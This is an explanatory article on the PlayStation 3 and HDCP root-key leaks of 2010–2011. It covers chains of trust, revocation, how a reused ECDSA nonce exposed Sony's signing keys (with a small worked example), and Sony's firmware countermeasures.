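# Leaked hardware root keys: the PlayStation 3 and HDCP master key compromises

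## What is a hardware root key, and what would revoking one mean?

Two secrets that protected much of the world's consumer electronics became public in late 2010 and early 2011. The first was the master key of HDCP (High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection), Intel's scheme for encrypting video on its way from a player to a screen. An unknown person posted it online in September 2010, and Intel confirmed on 16 September that it was genuine, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*. Balogh (2008), in *Content Protection for Digital Display Interfaces*, had counted over a billion HDMI interfaces equipped with HDCP. On 2 January 2011, the American hacker George Hotz published keys that sign software for Sony's PlayStation 3. Sony Computer Entertainment America's *Plaintiff's Ex Parte Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2011) puts sales of the console at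 over 41 million.

Balogh, who ran the company that licenses HDCP, was counting interfaces, and a television often has several. Even at four interfaces per device, Balogh's figure implies about 250 million devices. HDMI Licensing's *HDMI® Adopter Base Exceeds 1,000 Members* (2010) reports an installed base of over 1.5 billion HDMI products but does not count those with HDCP separately.

Both leaks exposed root keys. A device trusts a root key without checking it against anything else, and everything it trusts later depends on that key. With a hardware root key, the maker builds this trust into the chips themselves, where later software can't change it. Outsiders calculated the PlayStation 3 keys from what Sony and its consoles had already released. It was less clear how the HDCP master key got out. Silicon UK reported that Intel had confirmed the key but was still investigating how it had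 reached the internet.

### Shared keys and key pairs

In the older way of using a key, the sender and receiver hold the same one, which the sender uses to scramble a message and the receiver uses to unscramble it. CRE's *NIST Releases SP 800-57, Part 1, Rev. 3* quotes a passage in which NIST, the US standards institute, compares such a key to the combination of a safe, whose strength no longer matters once an adversary knows the combination. Everyone who has to open the safe must know the combination, so each new holder is another person who could leak it.

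Under HDCP, a video player and the television it is connected to compute a shared key. The player encrypts the video with this key, and the television uses it to decrypt the video. Anyone else who has the key can decrypt the video too.

A key pair consists of a signing key, which produces signatures, and a verification key, which checks them. Apple, for example, keeps its signing key secret, and every iPhone holds the matching verification key. Before Apple releases a software update, it uses the update and the signing key to calculate a signature, a number that fits only that update and that key. The phone checks the signature with its verification key and refuses the update if anybody has altered even one character since Apple signed it. The two keys are mathematically related, but with a sound method no practical calculation can derive the signing key from the verification key, so a phone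 can check Apple's signatures without being able to produce them.

The two keys in a pair need different kinds of protection. The signing key must stay secret, because anyone who has it can sign as the maker. The verification key can be public, but it must be protected from replacement, because an attacker who substitutes his own can then sign whatever he likes with the matching signing key. Sony used key pairs for PlayStation 3 software, with a signature method called ECDSA.

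### Where a device keeps its keys

Makers have three main places to put a key, and they differ in who can change the contents afterwards.

The boot ROM is the first code a chip runs. The factory builds it into the chip, and no update can alter it. It suits a verification key, which must not change but need not be secret. For example, the boot ROM of an iPhone contains the verification key of Apple's own root authority (Apple, *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*). Game consoles also have boot ROMs. In *Console Hacking 2010*, the talk in which the group fail0verflow presented its PlayStation 3 work, bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010) compared four consoles from the first Xbox onwards and found a boot ROM on the chip in every one.

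Fuses are tiny links in a chip that the factory can burn through once. The pattern of burnt and intact links stores a number. A boot ROM is identical in every chip of a given design, whereas fuses can give each chip its own number. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside Apple's chips, generates a random key during manufacture and burns it into the fuses. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, neither Apple nor its suppliers obtain a copy, and software on the device can have data processed with the key but cannot read the key itself. Fuses can also determine which outside key a device trusts. Intel's Boot Guard, which checks a PC's firmware (the built-in software that starts the machine), uses a hash, or short fingerprint, burnt into the hardware to determine whose signing key the PC will accept. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures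 in Firmware Key Management*, point out that nobody can change this fingerprint after a leak.

Everything else goes into flash memory, the ordinary rewritable storage of a phone or console. Flash has plenty of space and is easy to update, but it is also easy to copy or tamper with, so the device encrypts its contents under a key that depends on the fuses. If someone moves the storage from one Apple device to another, the files are unreadable because the second device has a different number in its fuses. The maker can use an update to replace a key in flash, but not one in the boot ROM or the fuses.

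The damage from a leaked key depends on how many devices share it. Apple's chips carry a UID key, which is unique to each device, and a GID key, which is the same in every device with a given chip model, such as the A15. A thief who extracted a phone's UID could use it to attack that phone, while the GID could help attack every device with that chip model.

Every HDCP player and screen has its own private key. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, a commentary from the week of the leak, explains that a single master key generates all of these private keys. Extracting the private key from one television exposes only that television's key, but anyone with the master key can compute any device's private key from the public number the device sends when it connects.

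### The chain of trust

A device cannot check every program it runs, because something would have to check the program that does the checking. A chain of trust therefore starts with a program that nothing checks, and each program checks the next one before running it.

MIT PDOS's *Case study*, a set of teaching notes on the iPhone, describes how the phone checks its software as it starts. At power-on, the chip runs the boot ROM, which uses its verification key to check the signature on a small program called the bootloader. If the signature is valid, the boot ROM runs the bootloader, which then checks the kernel, the core of the operating system. Apple can replace the bootloader and the kernel, provided it signs the new versions. It can never replace the boot ROM, and the phone has no way to check it. Apple describes this code as "implicitly trusted". A program named metldr has a comparable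 position in the PlayStation 3. It checks and starts the other loaders, and Sony cannot update it.

This design stops an outsider who alters a program in the chain, but not one who has obtained the signing key that matches the first verification key. That person can sign their own bootloader, and the boot ROM accepts the signature and start-up continues as normal. No part of the device has malfunctioned, and the signature doesn't show who made it.

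### Revocation, and what people mistake for it

Revoking a key means making devices stop accepting it. If an unmodified console in someone's home used to accept a forged program and now refuses it, the console's maker has revoked the key. Three common responses to a leak do not revoke the key, though press reports and company statements often present them as remedies.

Revoking a hardware root key can mean putting a new key into future products. At the end of 2025, according to Notebookcheck's *Sony faces an unfixable PS5 vulnerability as BootROM keys are dumped*, somebody published a set of keys from the PlayStation 5's boot ROM. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* describes the leak as alleged and cites another site's view that Sony could invalidate the keys only by changing the chips in consoles it has yet to make. If so, consoles already sold would keep the old keys.

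Makers also try to remove the leaked key from the internet. In January 2023, files that included private keys and firmware from AMI, which supplies many PC makers, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. AMI had GitHub take them down in June with a copyright notice. Matrosov and Pagani's firm, Binarly, later opened a free service where anyone could have firmware checked. Of the 12,662 firmware images users submitted, 1,258 contained keys that no finished product should rely on, and the most common was the leaked AMI key. The takedown had no effect on those machines, but installing new firmware could help their owners. By the time of their 2025 talk, Matrosov and Pagani had found no new firmware with the fault that year.

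The third response is to take legal action against the person who published the key, or anyone who builds something with it. Sony Computer Entertainment America asked a federal court in California to forbid Hotz to distribute the keys and his tools, and to impound them. Intel told reporters, according to TechSpot, that there were legal remedies against any device that exploited the HDCP leak. Such steps may well deter people, but they don't change what the consoles and televisions accept. Intel said it expected the large installed base of licensed devices to go on using HDCP.

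### How a website certificate is revoked and replaced

Revocation is routine on the web. When a browser opens a bank's site, the bank's server sends a certificate, a short file stating that a particular verification key belongs to that web address. A certificate authority, a company that confirms such claims, has signed the file. The browser checks that signature using its built-in list of authorities and their verification keys, then has the server prove that it holds the signing key that matches the certificate.

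A thief who copies the bank's signing key can run a false site that passes for the real one, if he can steer customers to it. The bank makes a new key pair, obtains a certificate for it and installs both on the server, which can take a few minutes. The thief's copy still matches the old certificate, so the bank also asks the authority to revoke that certificate. The authority adds the certificate's serial number to a list that it signs and publishes. Browsers that receive the list, either directly or in a condensed form from the browser's maker, then refuse the old certificate. Some browsers accept a certificate when they cannot check its status, but certificates also expire, so even a browser that missed the revocation will reject the old one within about a year.

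The root keys of this system can also be replaced. An authority's verification key sits in a list inside the browser or the operating system, and the maker of that software can edit the list. In 2011, browser makers edited their lists to stop trusting the root key of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, after an intruder had used its systems to issue false certificates. They sent the change to users in an ordinary software update.

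Personal computers have something similar below the operating system in Secure Boot, the check that a PC's firmware makes before it starts an operating system. Secure Boot includes a list, called dbx, of software that the PC must refuse. Updates can extend the list, but they can fail to reach some users. Matrosov and Pagani report that in July 2024 Microsoft added several modules that an attacker could use to bypass Secure Boot, but the industry's common copy of the list did not include them. For around six months, machines that relied on the common copy had no protection against a publicly known attack.

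### What Sony had built in

The PlayStation 3 also had revocation lists, but they did not cover every program. In a table based on Sony's specification, bushing and colleagues marked which of the console's programs Sony could update and which it could revoke. Sony could update and revoke games. It could update but not revoke the hypervisor, which supervises the rest of the system, and it could do neither with metldr.

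Sony Computer Entertainment America told the court where it kept each key in its pair. One is stored in encrypted form inside the console, which uses it to check signatures. Sony keeps the other, the signing key, which is not in the console's code or hardware or in any authorised game. Nobody could have found the signing key by taking a PlayStation 3 apart; fail0verflow calculated it instead from signatures that Sony had made. Sony had built more than 41 million consoles to accept signatures made with that key. Even if Sony destroyed its own copy, a console that still held the old verification key would go on accepting signatures from anyone else who had the signing key.

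## How were the PlayStation 3 signing keys recovered?

Sony released the PlayStation 3 in November 2006, and about four years passed before anyone could reliably run unauthorised software on it. One possible reason is that hobbyists had little need to, because the console's OtherOS feature let owners install Linux, a free operating system, and run their own programs. According to *Playstation 3 Hacking* (Steil, 2010), Sony sponsored the work of adapting Linux to the console. Linux ran under the hypervisor, which blocked its access to some of the hardware, including the 3D graphics.

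In September 2009 Sony released a slimmer model without OtherOS. George Hotz then started trying to hack the older model, and in January 2010, after five weeks' work, he announced that he had succeeded, as Martin (2010) reported in *PS3 hacked, public release soon?*. Hotz disturbed the electrical signals to the console's memory as the hypervisor withdrew his access to part of it. The hypervisor then treated that memory as free, but Hotz could still write to it and use it to reach the hypervisor itself. The method needed awkward extra hardware, often failed, and gave him no signing keys. In April, Sony's firmware update 3.21 removed OtherOS from the older consoles as well. Owners who refused the update lost online play.

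### Did the removal of Linux attract the attackers?

The group fail0verflow, already known for breaking Nintendo's Wii, said it had recovered the PlayStation 3 signing keys. One member, pytey, told the BBC that the group attacked the console because it "became a valid target" when Sony removed OtherOS. The work took months, according to BBC News' *iPhone hacker publishes secret Sony PlayStation 3 key*. The Escapist reported that the group also claimed the PlayStation 3 had seemed secure only because nobody was really trying to break it.

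On 29 December 2010 the group presented its results at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Berlin. Michael Steil, who was not a member of the group, joined the speakers to present the statistical part of the argument. He showed a table of 13 devices that listed how long hackers had taken to break them and why they had done it. He gave times for seven consoles. In the last column, "homebrew" means programs that hobbyists write without the maker's approval.

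| Console | Released | Protection | Time to first break | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameCube | 2001 | encrypted start-up | 12 months | homebrew |
| Xbox | 2001 | encrypted and signed start-up, signed programs | 4 months | Linux, homebrew |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | signed and encrypted programs | 6 months | homebrew |
| PSP | 2004 | signed start-up and programs | 2 months | homebrew |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | encrypted and signed start-up and programs, encrypted memory, hypervisor, fuses | 12 months | Linux, homebrew |
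| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | encrypted and signed start-up and programs, hypervisor, fuses, isolated core | 4 years | homebrew, piracy |
| Wii | 2006 | encrypted start-up | 1 month | Linux |

Steil argued that the time taken to hack the PlayStation 3 should be counted from when Sony closed the system to Linux, not from when the console went on sale. That reduces the figure from four years to 12 months, the same as for the Xbox 360, which had comparable protection. He also told the audience that "correlation is not causation", according to *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail*, a transcript of the talk that later became a court exhibit.

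The table does suggest that hackers' attention matters as well as the strength of the protection. The GameCube had weak protection and still lasted a year, which Steil attributes to hackers being busy with the more powerful Xbox. But the PlayStation 3 is the only console in the table that he credits with official Linux support, so the argument about Linux rests on one case. It also depends on the choice of dates. Steil's figure is close to the 11 months between the slim model of September 2009 and August 2010, when an Australian company, OzMods, announced PSJailbreak, a USB stick that let the console run copied games. Steil concedes that a commercial product had come first this time and that piracy seems to have been a key motive. Counting from the slim model to fail0verflow's own talk gives 15 months, and counting from the April update to the talk gives less than nine.

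Readers of Steil's article also pointed out that the table leaves out the hackers who altered the software of the Xbox 360's disc drive in 2006 so that it would play copied games. One reader, Felix, defended the omission because the drive was a separate target, but suggested giving it its own row. Adding that row would weaken the table's support for Steil's view that piracy is normally a side effect of hacking for other purposes.

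The removal of Linux plausibly explains why fail0verflow started work, since the members gave it as their reason. There is much less support for Steil's claim that the console might never have been hacked if Sony had kept OtherOS. Hotz began before Sony removed the feature from existing consoles, and Martin quotes him as saying that the machine was "supposed to be unhackable", which sounds more like a challenge than a grievance. The makers of PSJailbreak, who had a product to sell, found the vulnerability that fail0verflow used to get into the console.

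### From power-on to a game

The PlayStation 3 contains a Cell processor, an IBM design with one main core and several small ones. Each small core has its own 256 kilobytes of memory. Normally the main core can read and alter this memory, or stop the small core to inspect it. Sony used a mode called isolation to prevent that. In this mode the hardware loads a program into a small core, decrypts and verifies it, then locks nearly all of the core's memory and disables the inspection features. The main core can still pass data in and out through a small open area, but it cannot see the program or any keys it contains.

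Sony put the most sensitive programs in the chain of trust, the loaders, into isolated cores. A loader decrypts another program, checks its signature and starts it. After the boot ROM, the chain runs in this order:

| Program | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| bootldr | isolated core | checks and starts lv0 |
| lv0 | main core | prepares the main core and has an isolated core start metldr |
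| metldr | isolated core | checks and starts each of the loaders below |
| lv1ldr | isolated core | checks and starts lv1, the hypervisor |
| lv2ldr | isolated core | checks and starts lv2, the game system |
| appldr | isolated core | checks and starts games |

The console runs metldr again each time it needs another loader, so the hypervisor, the game system and every game depend on it. lv0 does not, because bootldr checks it. In a comment in Slashdot's *PS3 Encryption Keys Leaked*, a fail0verflow member called metldr the "second root" of the start-up process, after bootldr.

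Sony delivered all of these programs in encrypted files. A loader uses its own decryption key to decrypt the start of a file, which contains Sony's signature and further keys and hashes for the rest. Because the signature is encrypted too, outsiders without the loader's key could not read it or find any mistake in how Sony made its signatures.

### How the group got into an isolated core

PSJailbreak imitated several USB devices at once and exploited an error in how the game system handled them to run its own code in lv2. The hypervisor and the isolated cores were still intact, but copying games did not require breaking them. The hypervisor kept programs apart but did not check that they were signed, so a modified game system could run copied games from the hard disk.

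fail0verflow used the same error to load AsbestOS, a program it had written to replace the game system with Linux. It worked on the slim model too, and the group saw no technical reason for Sony to have dropped Linux there. AsbestOS also let the members control the console from a PC. They could now send Sony's encrypted programs to an isolated core and get them back decrypted, because the core did not check where a request came from. This gave them Sony's code to study, but the keys remained in the locked memory.

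A flaw in how the loader lv2ldr handled revocation lists exposed the keys. Before lv2ldr started a program, it checked the program against such a list. The main core placed the list in the open area of the isolated core's memory, and lv2ldr copied it to the locked area before checking its signature, so that an attacker couldn't change the list after the check. But lv2ldr read the list's length from the list itself and never checked whether it would fit. An overlong list overwrote the loader's own instructions with the attacker's. Those instructions then ran inside the locked area, where they could read the keys and copy them out.

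The group could also store an overlong list in the console's flash memory, so that its code ran at every start without a USB stick. The flaw was still an ordinary programming error, of a kind that makers often correct with an update. Exploiting it revealed the loaders' decryption keys, which finally let the group read Sony's signatures, but it did not reveal a signing key, because Sony had never put one in the console.

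### How ECDSA makes a signature

Sony used ECDSA, a method based on an elliptic curve, which here means a set of points with a rule for adding any two to get another. The starting point, G, is public. Adding G to itself m times gives a point called mG. A computer can calculate mG quickly even when m is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way to recover m from mG. The multiples of G repeat after N steps, so the method works with remainders after division by N, written "mod N".

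The maker chooses a secret number k, which is the signing key, and calculates the point Q = kG, which is the verification key. To sign a file, the maker's software first reduces the file to a number e, its hash. Then it picks a nonce m, a fresh secret number, and calculates

R = (mG)x mod N

S = (e + kR)/m mod N

where (mG)x is the horizontal coordinate of the point mG. The signature is the pair R and S. Division works a little differently here: to divide by m, the software multiplies by the number that gives 1 when multiplied by m, mod N.

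A console that receives the file computes e itself, then calculates the point (e/S)G + (R/S)Q. Since Q is kG, this point equals ((e + kR)/S)G, and the formula for S makes (e + kR)/S equal to m. The console therefore gets mG without knowing m or k. It accepts the signature if the point's horizontal coordinate matches R.

### What happens when the nonce repeats

The formula for R doesn't help an attacker find k, because recovering m from mG is infeasible. The formula for S involves only simple algebra, but it has two unknowns, m and k, so one equation isn't enough to determine both. Another signature with a new nonce doesn't help, because it adds another unknown along with another equation.

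If the maker uses the same m again, the extra signature brings an equation and no new unknown. It is also easy to spot, because the same m always produces the same R. For two files with hashes e1 and e2,

S1 = (e1 + kR)/m mod N

S2 = (e2 + kR)/m mod N

Subtracting one from the other removes the term with k:

S1 − S2 = (e1 − e2)/m mod N

Rearranging this gives the nonce, and putting the nonce back into the equation for S1 gives the signing key:

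m = (e1 − e2)/(S1 − S2) mod N

k = (mS1 − e1)/R mod N

As an example with small numbers, let N = 101, k = 37 and m = 15. R is set to 20 here, though in a real signature it comes from the curve. Dividing by 15 modulo 101 means multiplying by 27, because 15 × 27 = 405, which is 1 more than 4 × 101.

The maker signs a file with the hash e1 = 10. The numerator is 10 + 37 × 20 = 750, and 750/15 = 50, so S1 = 50. For a second file, with the hash e2 = 64, the numerator is 64 + 740 = 804, which leaves a remainder of 97 when divided by 101. Multiplying 97 by 27 gives 2,619, which leaves a remainder of 94 when divided by 101, so S2 = 94.

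An attacker has the two files, so he can calculate both hashes, and he can read the signatures (20, 50) and (20, 94). Both begin with 20, which tells him that the nonce has repeated. The difference between the hashes is 54 and the difference between the S values is 44, so m = 54/44. Dividing by 44 means multiplying by 62, because 44 × 62 = 2,728, which is 1 more than 27 × 101. Then 54 × 62 = 3,348, which leaves 15. That is the nonce. The signing key follows from the first signature:

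k = (15 × 50 − 10)/20 = 740/20 = 37

The attacker can now sign a file of his own. If its hash is 30, he calculates S = (30 + 740)/15 mod 101 = 85. The signature (20, 85) is as valid as one from the maker.

With N = 101, he could also have found k by trying every possible value. But pytey told the BBC that deriving the private key from the public one would take billions of years for a key of realistic size. The algebra takes the same few steps however large the numbers are. Sony's signatures were vulnerable to it even though the elliptic curve itself was sound.

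### Why did Sony's nonce repeat?

Members of fail0verflow told the BBC that Sony had written its own signing software, which used a constant number for each signature. Jean-Marc Desperrier quoted a more exact description in *Alleged recovery of PS3 ECDSA private key from signatures*, a newsgroup discussion that Grieu started in 2010. Each type of loader had its own number, m, with no pattern from one loader to the next, but Sony kept the same m for every version of a given loader. An attacker therefore needed signatures on two versions of the same loader, which Sony's updates supplied.

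That detail makes the mistake look more like a misunderstanding than a faulty random number generator. Sony's programmers seem to have chosen m once along with each key and stored the two together. Schneier (2011), in *Sony PS3 Security Broken*, wrote that Sony had paid too little attention to its generator, and Tom St Denis, in the newsgroup, likewise thought that the company had failed to set it up properly. A faulty generator could repeat itself, but it would be odd for it to return to the same number whenever Sony signed one type of loader and to a different number for another. The description that Desperrier quoted also suggests a misunderstanding, though none of these people had seen Sony's software.

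Programmers could easily have misunderstood the importance of an unpredictable nonce. A contributor to *What has gone wrong with RNGs in practice* (2013), a mailing-list discussion about random number generators, doubted that an early official description of DSA, the older method from which ECDSA derives, would make it clear to a programmer in a hurry. fail0verflow had itself used ECDSA to protect updates for its Wii software, and showed the audience its code, which reads 30 random bytes for every signature.

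Cryptographers also blamed the signature method itself. Peter Gutmann, another participant in the newsgroup discussion, called DSA and ECDSA "extremely brittle" and thought there was much less to get wrong in RSA, an older method. Grieu pointed out that a single calculation error while signing can also reveal an RSA private key if the signer uses one common shortcut. But ECDSA needs a new secret nonce for every signature, and repeating one exactly is only the most obvious mistake. ImperialViolet (2013), a cryptography blog, notes that leaking just a few bits of each nonce is enough to break the key, given enough signatures.

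### Who did what between 29 December and 9 January

segher, a member of fail0verflow who later also spoke about the group's work on the HDCP master key, says that he found the mistake and derived the private keys from it. He explained the algebra at the talk on 29 December. The group had the keys for lv2, for revocation lists and for the packages in which Sony delivers software. One speaker claimed the keys for lv1 as well, but a colleague corrected him on stage, because they had not managed to get into the loader concerned. Nor could they sign games, since they hadn't extracted what they needed from appldr.

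The group decided to publish its method and tools but not the keys. Hector Martin Cantero, the member known as marcan, later said this was because the group feared legal repercussions, and added that "we told people exactly how to calculate them, and they did". However, Sony Computer Entertainment America alleged in a court filing that within two days of the talk the group was publishing code, tools and "scrambled or encrypted keys".

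Hotz went back to work after seeing the talk. He found his own way into metldr, extracted its decryption key, and applied fail0verflow's algebra to the signatures he could then read. Hotz wrote that the group "had several keys but not the root key" and that he had used their discoveries to find it. The group agreed, writing that he had exploited metldr and then used their trick. He did not publish his metldr exploit and told the BBC that there was no reason to.

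Hotz published the metldr keys on his website on 2 January 2011. On 7 January he posted a video of a console running firmware he had modified and signed. He released a modified version of Sony's firmware 3.55 on 8 January, and signing tools on 9 January. Programmers had to write their own software to use the keys alone, but the firmware and tools let less skilled people install unauthorised programs or sign their own. By the time Sony went to court that month, its lawyers could cite a press report of the first copied game running on an unmodified PlayStation 3.

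fail0verflow told the BBC that it disagreed with the release, which it expected "to make piracy easier without accomplishing anything intrinsically useful". Hotz said that he hated the fact that it enabled piracy, and that publishing the key was mostly academic. The group's position was not so far from his, however. It had explained in public how to calculate Sony's signing keys, and anyone with its skills could have followed the instructions.

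### What the metldr keys added

Before 2 January, fail0verflow had broken the console at several separate points. To get the keys for another level, an attacker had to break into that level's loader, and a future update could fix the flaws the group had used. Because metldr starts all the later loaders, its decryption key works on all of them. An attacker could take lv1ldr or appldr from an update file, decrypt it on an ordinary PC and look for the keys inside. With the signing key, the attacker could also replace a loader with a custom one that metldr would accept.

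This also affected future software. Make's *PS3 root key found* (2011) passed on an explanation from Reddit that Sony could build new consoles with a different metldr key, but would then need separate updates for the old ones. Those updates would still have to work with the old key, so anyone who had it could decrypt them. Cantero agreed that the metldr key further damaged the console's security, "especially with respect to newer, future firmwares", and so made it easier to copy newer games. Hotz said that the key also worked for Sony's handheld PlayStation Portable.

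Sony had signed lv0 in the same faulty way, but neither fail0verflow nor Hotz could recover its signing key at the time because they lacked the decryption key in bootldr, which was needed to read the signatures. About two years later, a fail0verflow member wrote on Slashdot that lv0's signing key had been "doomed from the start".

### Nonces that need no random numbers

The algebra works only if the same nonce appears with two different hashes. ImperialViolet explains that signing software can prevent this by hashing the message together with the private key and using the result as the nonce, instead of picking one at random. Different messages then get different nonces, which nobody can predict without the private key. If the maker signs the same message again, the nonce repeats, but so do e, R and S, so subtracting one signature from the other leaves zero on both sides. Ed25519, a newer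 signature method, works this way by design, and the blog's author added this technique to OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, as an option for older methods.

The idea of using the private key to generate the nonce predates the PlayStation 3 break. In 2008 a contributor to the mailing-list thread *The perils of security tools* proposed hashing the private key with the output of the random number generator, so that an attacker who could predict the output still could not work out the nonce. This simple version would not have saved Sony if its software had supplied the same "random" number every time, because the hash would also have repeated. To prevent that, the message has to be hashed as well. The contributor also described a variant for nonces that are secret but repeat.

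Repeated nonces continued to appear after 2010. *Randomness of random in Cisco ASA* (Benadjila and Ebalard, 2023) examined more than 250 million certificates of the kind that websites and network equipment use. About 313,000 of them used ECDSA and came from Cisco's ASA firewalls, which companies use to protect their networks. About 82,000 of these (about 26 per cent) had a nonce that also appeared in another certificate, and about 113,000 shared a key with another certificate.

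This time the devices drew their "random" numbers from poor sources rather than a stored constant. Depending on the firmware version, they used sources such as a clock rounded to the nearest hundredth of a second or a generator that had not been given a starting value, so separate devices could produce the same numbers. Cisco had dealt with a related weakness in 2019, but Benadjila and Ebalard found vulnerable firmware versions that Cisco's earlier notice had not covered.

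An attacker who finds two certificates signed with the same nonce and the same key can calculate both the nonce and the key. If two firewalls use the same nonce with different keys, he has two equations with three unknowns and cannot find either key from them alone. But once he knows a nonce from a matching pair, he can put it into the equation for any other certificate that uses it, solve for that device's key, and use that key to find further nonces. Benadjila and Ebalard recovered more keys by repeating this process over ten steps. Each key belonged to one firewall or a small number of them, whereas Sony had used its metldr signing key for every PlayStation 3 it sold.

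## What could Sony repair after the keys were public?

Sony could still replace most of the software on a PlayStation 3, but not the two programs at the start of the chain of trust. Using Sony's specification, bushing and colleagues listed the possibilities in the table. In the last column, revoking a program means making the console refuse a version Sony had once signed.

| Program | What it does | Can Sony update it? | Can Sony revoke it? |
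|---|---|---|---|
| bootldr | checks and starts lv0 | no | no |
| lv0 | prepares the main core | yes | no |
| metldr | checks and starts the loaders | no | no |
| lv1ldr | checks and starts the hypervisor | yes | no |
| lv1 | hypervisor | yes | no |
| isoldr | decrypts small security modules | yes | no |
| lv2ldr | checks and starts the game system | yes | no |
| lv2 | game system | yes | yes |
| appldr | checks and starts games | yes | yes |
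| games | run for the player | yes | yes |

If Sony found a flaw in the game system, it could issue a corrected version and add the faulty one to a list of programs the console must refuse. It could also correct lv0 or the hypervisor, but a console would still start the old version if someone reinstalled it, because that version had a genuine Sony signature. Sony could not correct or block bootldr or metldr, so a flaw in either, or the leak of a key they relied on, would last as long as the console.

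Revocation lists were little help against leaked signing keys because Sony could list only programs it knew about, and anyone with a key could sign a new program. fail0verflow had also recovered the key that signs the lists, which would let an attacker replace Sony's list with an empty one. To stop forged programs, Sony had to give consoles new verification keys and make them reject the old ones.

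### Firmware 3.56 and 3.60

Sony announced firmware 3.56 on 26 January 2011, 17 days after Hotz released his signing tools. In *PS3 System Software Update (v3.56)*, Sony executive Eric Lempel (2011) called it "a minor update that adds a security patch" and gave no details. Sony had described version 3.55 in the same words in December, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *PS3 update*.

Within hours of the release of firmware 3.56, the programmer Youness Alaoui had unpacked it. Make's *New PS3 firmware hacked within hours…* (2011) reported that he had published its signing keys, which would have allowed hackers to produce modified versions. Softpedia reported instead that Alaoui had found the decryption keys, but that Sony had fixed the way it signed software, so unofficial programs would not run on an updated console.

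Softpedia's account fits later reports. On 6 March, HITB's *New Exploit Discovered For PlayStation 3 Firmware 3.56* (2011) reported that there was still no working way to run unauthorised software on 3.56. In October 2012, GamesIndustry.biz's *Tech Focus* wrote that only Sony could produce code for consoles with 3.56 or later. The account also makes technical sense, because the leaked metldr key could decrypt the loaders in 3.56, but no loader contains a signing key.

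Sony also seems to have stopped reusing the nonce that had exposed its old signing keys. Otherwise, hackers could have calculated the new signing keys the same way, but nobody had published any by October 2012, even though Sony had released many more updates by then.

Firmware 3.56 may have been vulnerable even though no break was made public. HITB also reported that the hacker Mathieu Hervais claimed to have found a bug in it that gave access to metldr. He refused to release it because Sony was suing other hackers.

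With firmware 3.60, released in March 2011, Sony made its updates hard to read as well as hard to forge. Until then the loaders had been separate files, which anyone with the metldr key could decrypt. PSDevWiki's *Boot Order*, a technical reference maintained by hobbyists, says Sony moved all the loaders inside lv0, which only bootldr could decrypt. The bootldr key was still secret. Sony could not change metldr, but it could keep people who had the metldr key from getting the files that metldr handled. GamesIndustry.biz says the change "effectively mothballed metldr". Infosecurity Magazine's *Sony PS3 hacked again* credits 3.60 with closing most of the known holes.

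### How could old games keep working?

Sony had signed existing games with the old keys and could not alter discs it had already sold. A console that used only new verification keys would have rejected almost every game released before 2011.

Sony could include in new firmware a list of the hashes of every program it had signed with an old key. The console would then run a program signed with an old key only if the signature was valid and the program's hash was on the list. Genuine old games would still run, but the console would reject a program that a hacker had newly signed with a leaked key, even though its signature was valid.

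Such a list would take little space. Sony Computer Entertainment America (2012) told the US Copyright Office that there were more than a thousand PlayStation 3 games. At 20 bytes per hash, a thousand programs need about 20 kilobytes. Even if each game had 20 separately signed programs and patches, the list would take about 400 kilobytes.

It is less certain that Sony did this. Image Quality Matters (2011), a blog about games technology, wrote in February that there was "no doubt" Sony was compiling such a list, but this was a prediction and the blog gave no source at Sony. GamesIndustry.biz describes a different measure, a blacklist of the specific signing method that fail0verflow's tools used. A blacklist works only if forged signatures differ recognisably from Sony's own. Someone who knows both the signing key and the nonce can make signatures with no such difference, so a blacklist would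 have stopped existing tools but not a better one. Sony may have used both methods. Of the two, only the list of approved programs would explain why consoles on later firmware resisted forgeries for so long while still playing old discs.

### Why a console on 3.55 stayed open

These repairs worked only if the owner installed the update. A console with firmware 3.55 still had the old verification keys and no list of approved programs, so it accepted modified firmware from a USB stick as if Sony had made it. Once the owner installed 3.56, the console checked new updates with the new keys and rejected the same modified firmware.

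Sony could not force an update on a console that its owner kept offline, but it could withhold features from owners who refused to update. It had done this in 2010 with version 3.21, which removed Linux. PlayStation Blog's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010) says that owners who declined it would lose access to the online PlayStation Network (PSN), any games or Blu-ray films that needed the new version, and some video streamed from other devices in the home. After January 2011 Sony used the same approach with 3.56. According to Destructoid's *PS3 finally gets some a Firmware update after eight years*, only consoles with 3.56 could sign in to PSN. Hackers wrote a program that made a console on 3.55 report the newer version number, but HITB noted that this did not restore access.

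The penalties became less effective as hackers found ways to avoid them. New games required keys that firmware 3.55 lacked, but in 2011 someone began selling a USB dongle called TrueBlue that let some of these games run on 3.55. Its makers decrypted the games and re-signed them with a variant of fail0verflow's tools. GamesIndustry.biz took this as a sign that someone had extracted decryption keys from Sony's latest updates, well before any of those keys became public. The passphrase that consoles use to connect to PSN also leaked, and it leaked again after Sony changed it.

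### Downgrading

An owner who had already installed a later version could try to downgrade, as hackers had done in 2010 after firmware 3.42 closed the USB flaw behind PSJailbreak. According to bushing and colleagues, the hackers returned to 3.41 through a service mode that Sony's technicians could start with a special USB device. The console checked that the device held a secret key, but hackers had extracted that key, and they used a leaked Sony service program to complete the downgrade.

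Later downgrades were done through the hardware. Image Quality Matters pointed out in February 2011 that an owner could write an older firmware version directly to the console's flash chips. The console still starts normally because bootldr checks the old lv0, finds a genuine Sony signature and runs it. Nothing in the console can detect that Sony has since issued a better version. This is the practical consequence of the "no" for lv0 in the table's last column.

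The Xbox 360 had a defence against downgrading. A Microsoft update could burn a fuse inside the processor, after which the console would not run software from before that fuse was burnt. Rewriting the flash memory did not undo this. According to course slides from the University of Arizona, the PlayStation 3 did not use its fuses this way, which made downgrading easier than on the Xbox 360.

Still, writing to flash chips required the owner to open the console and attach extra equipment, whereas in January 2011 a beginner could compromise any PlayStation 3 on the market with a file on a USB stick. Sony could no longer secure those consoles against a determined owner, but it had made the attack too much trouble for many other owners.

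### New consoles with a different metldr

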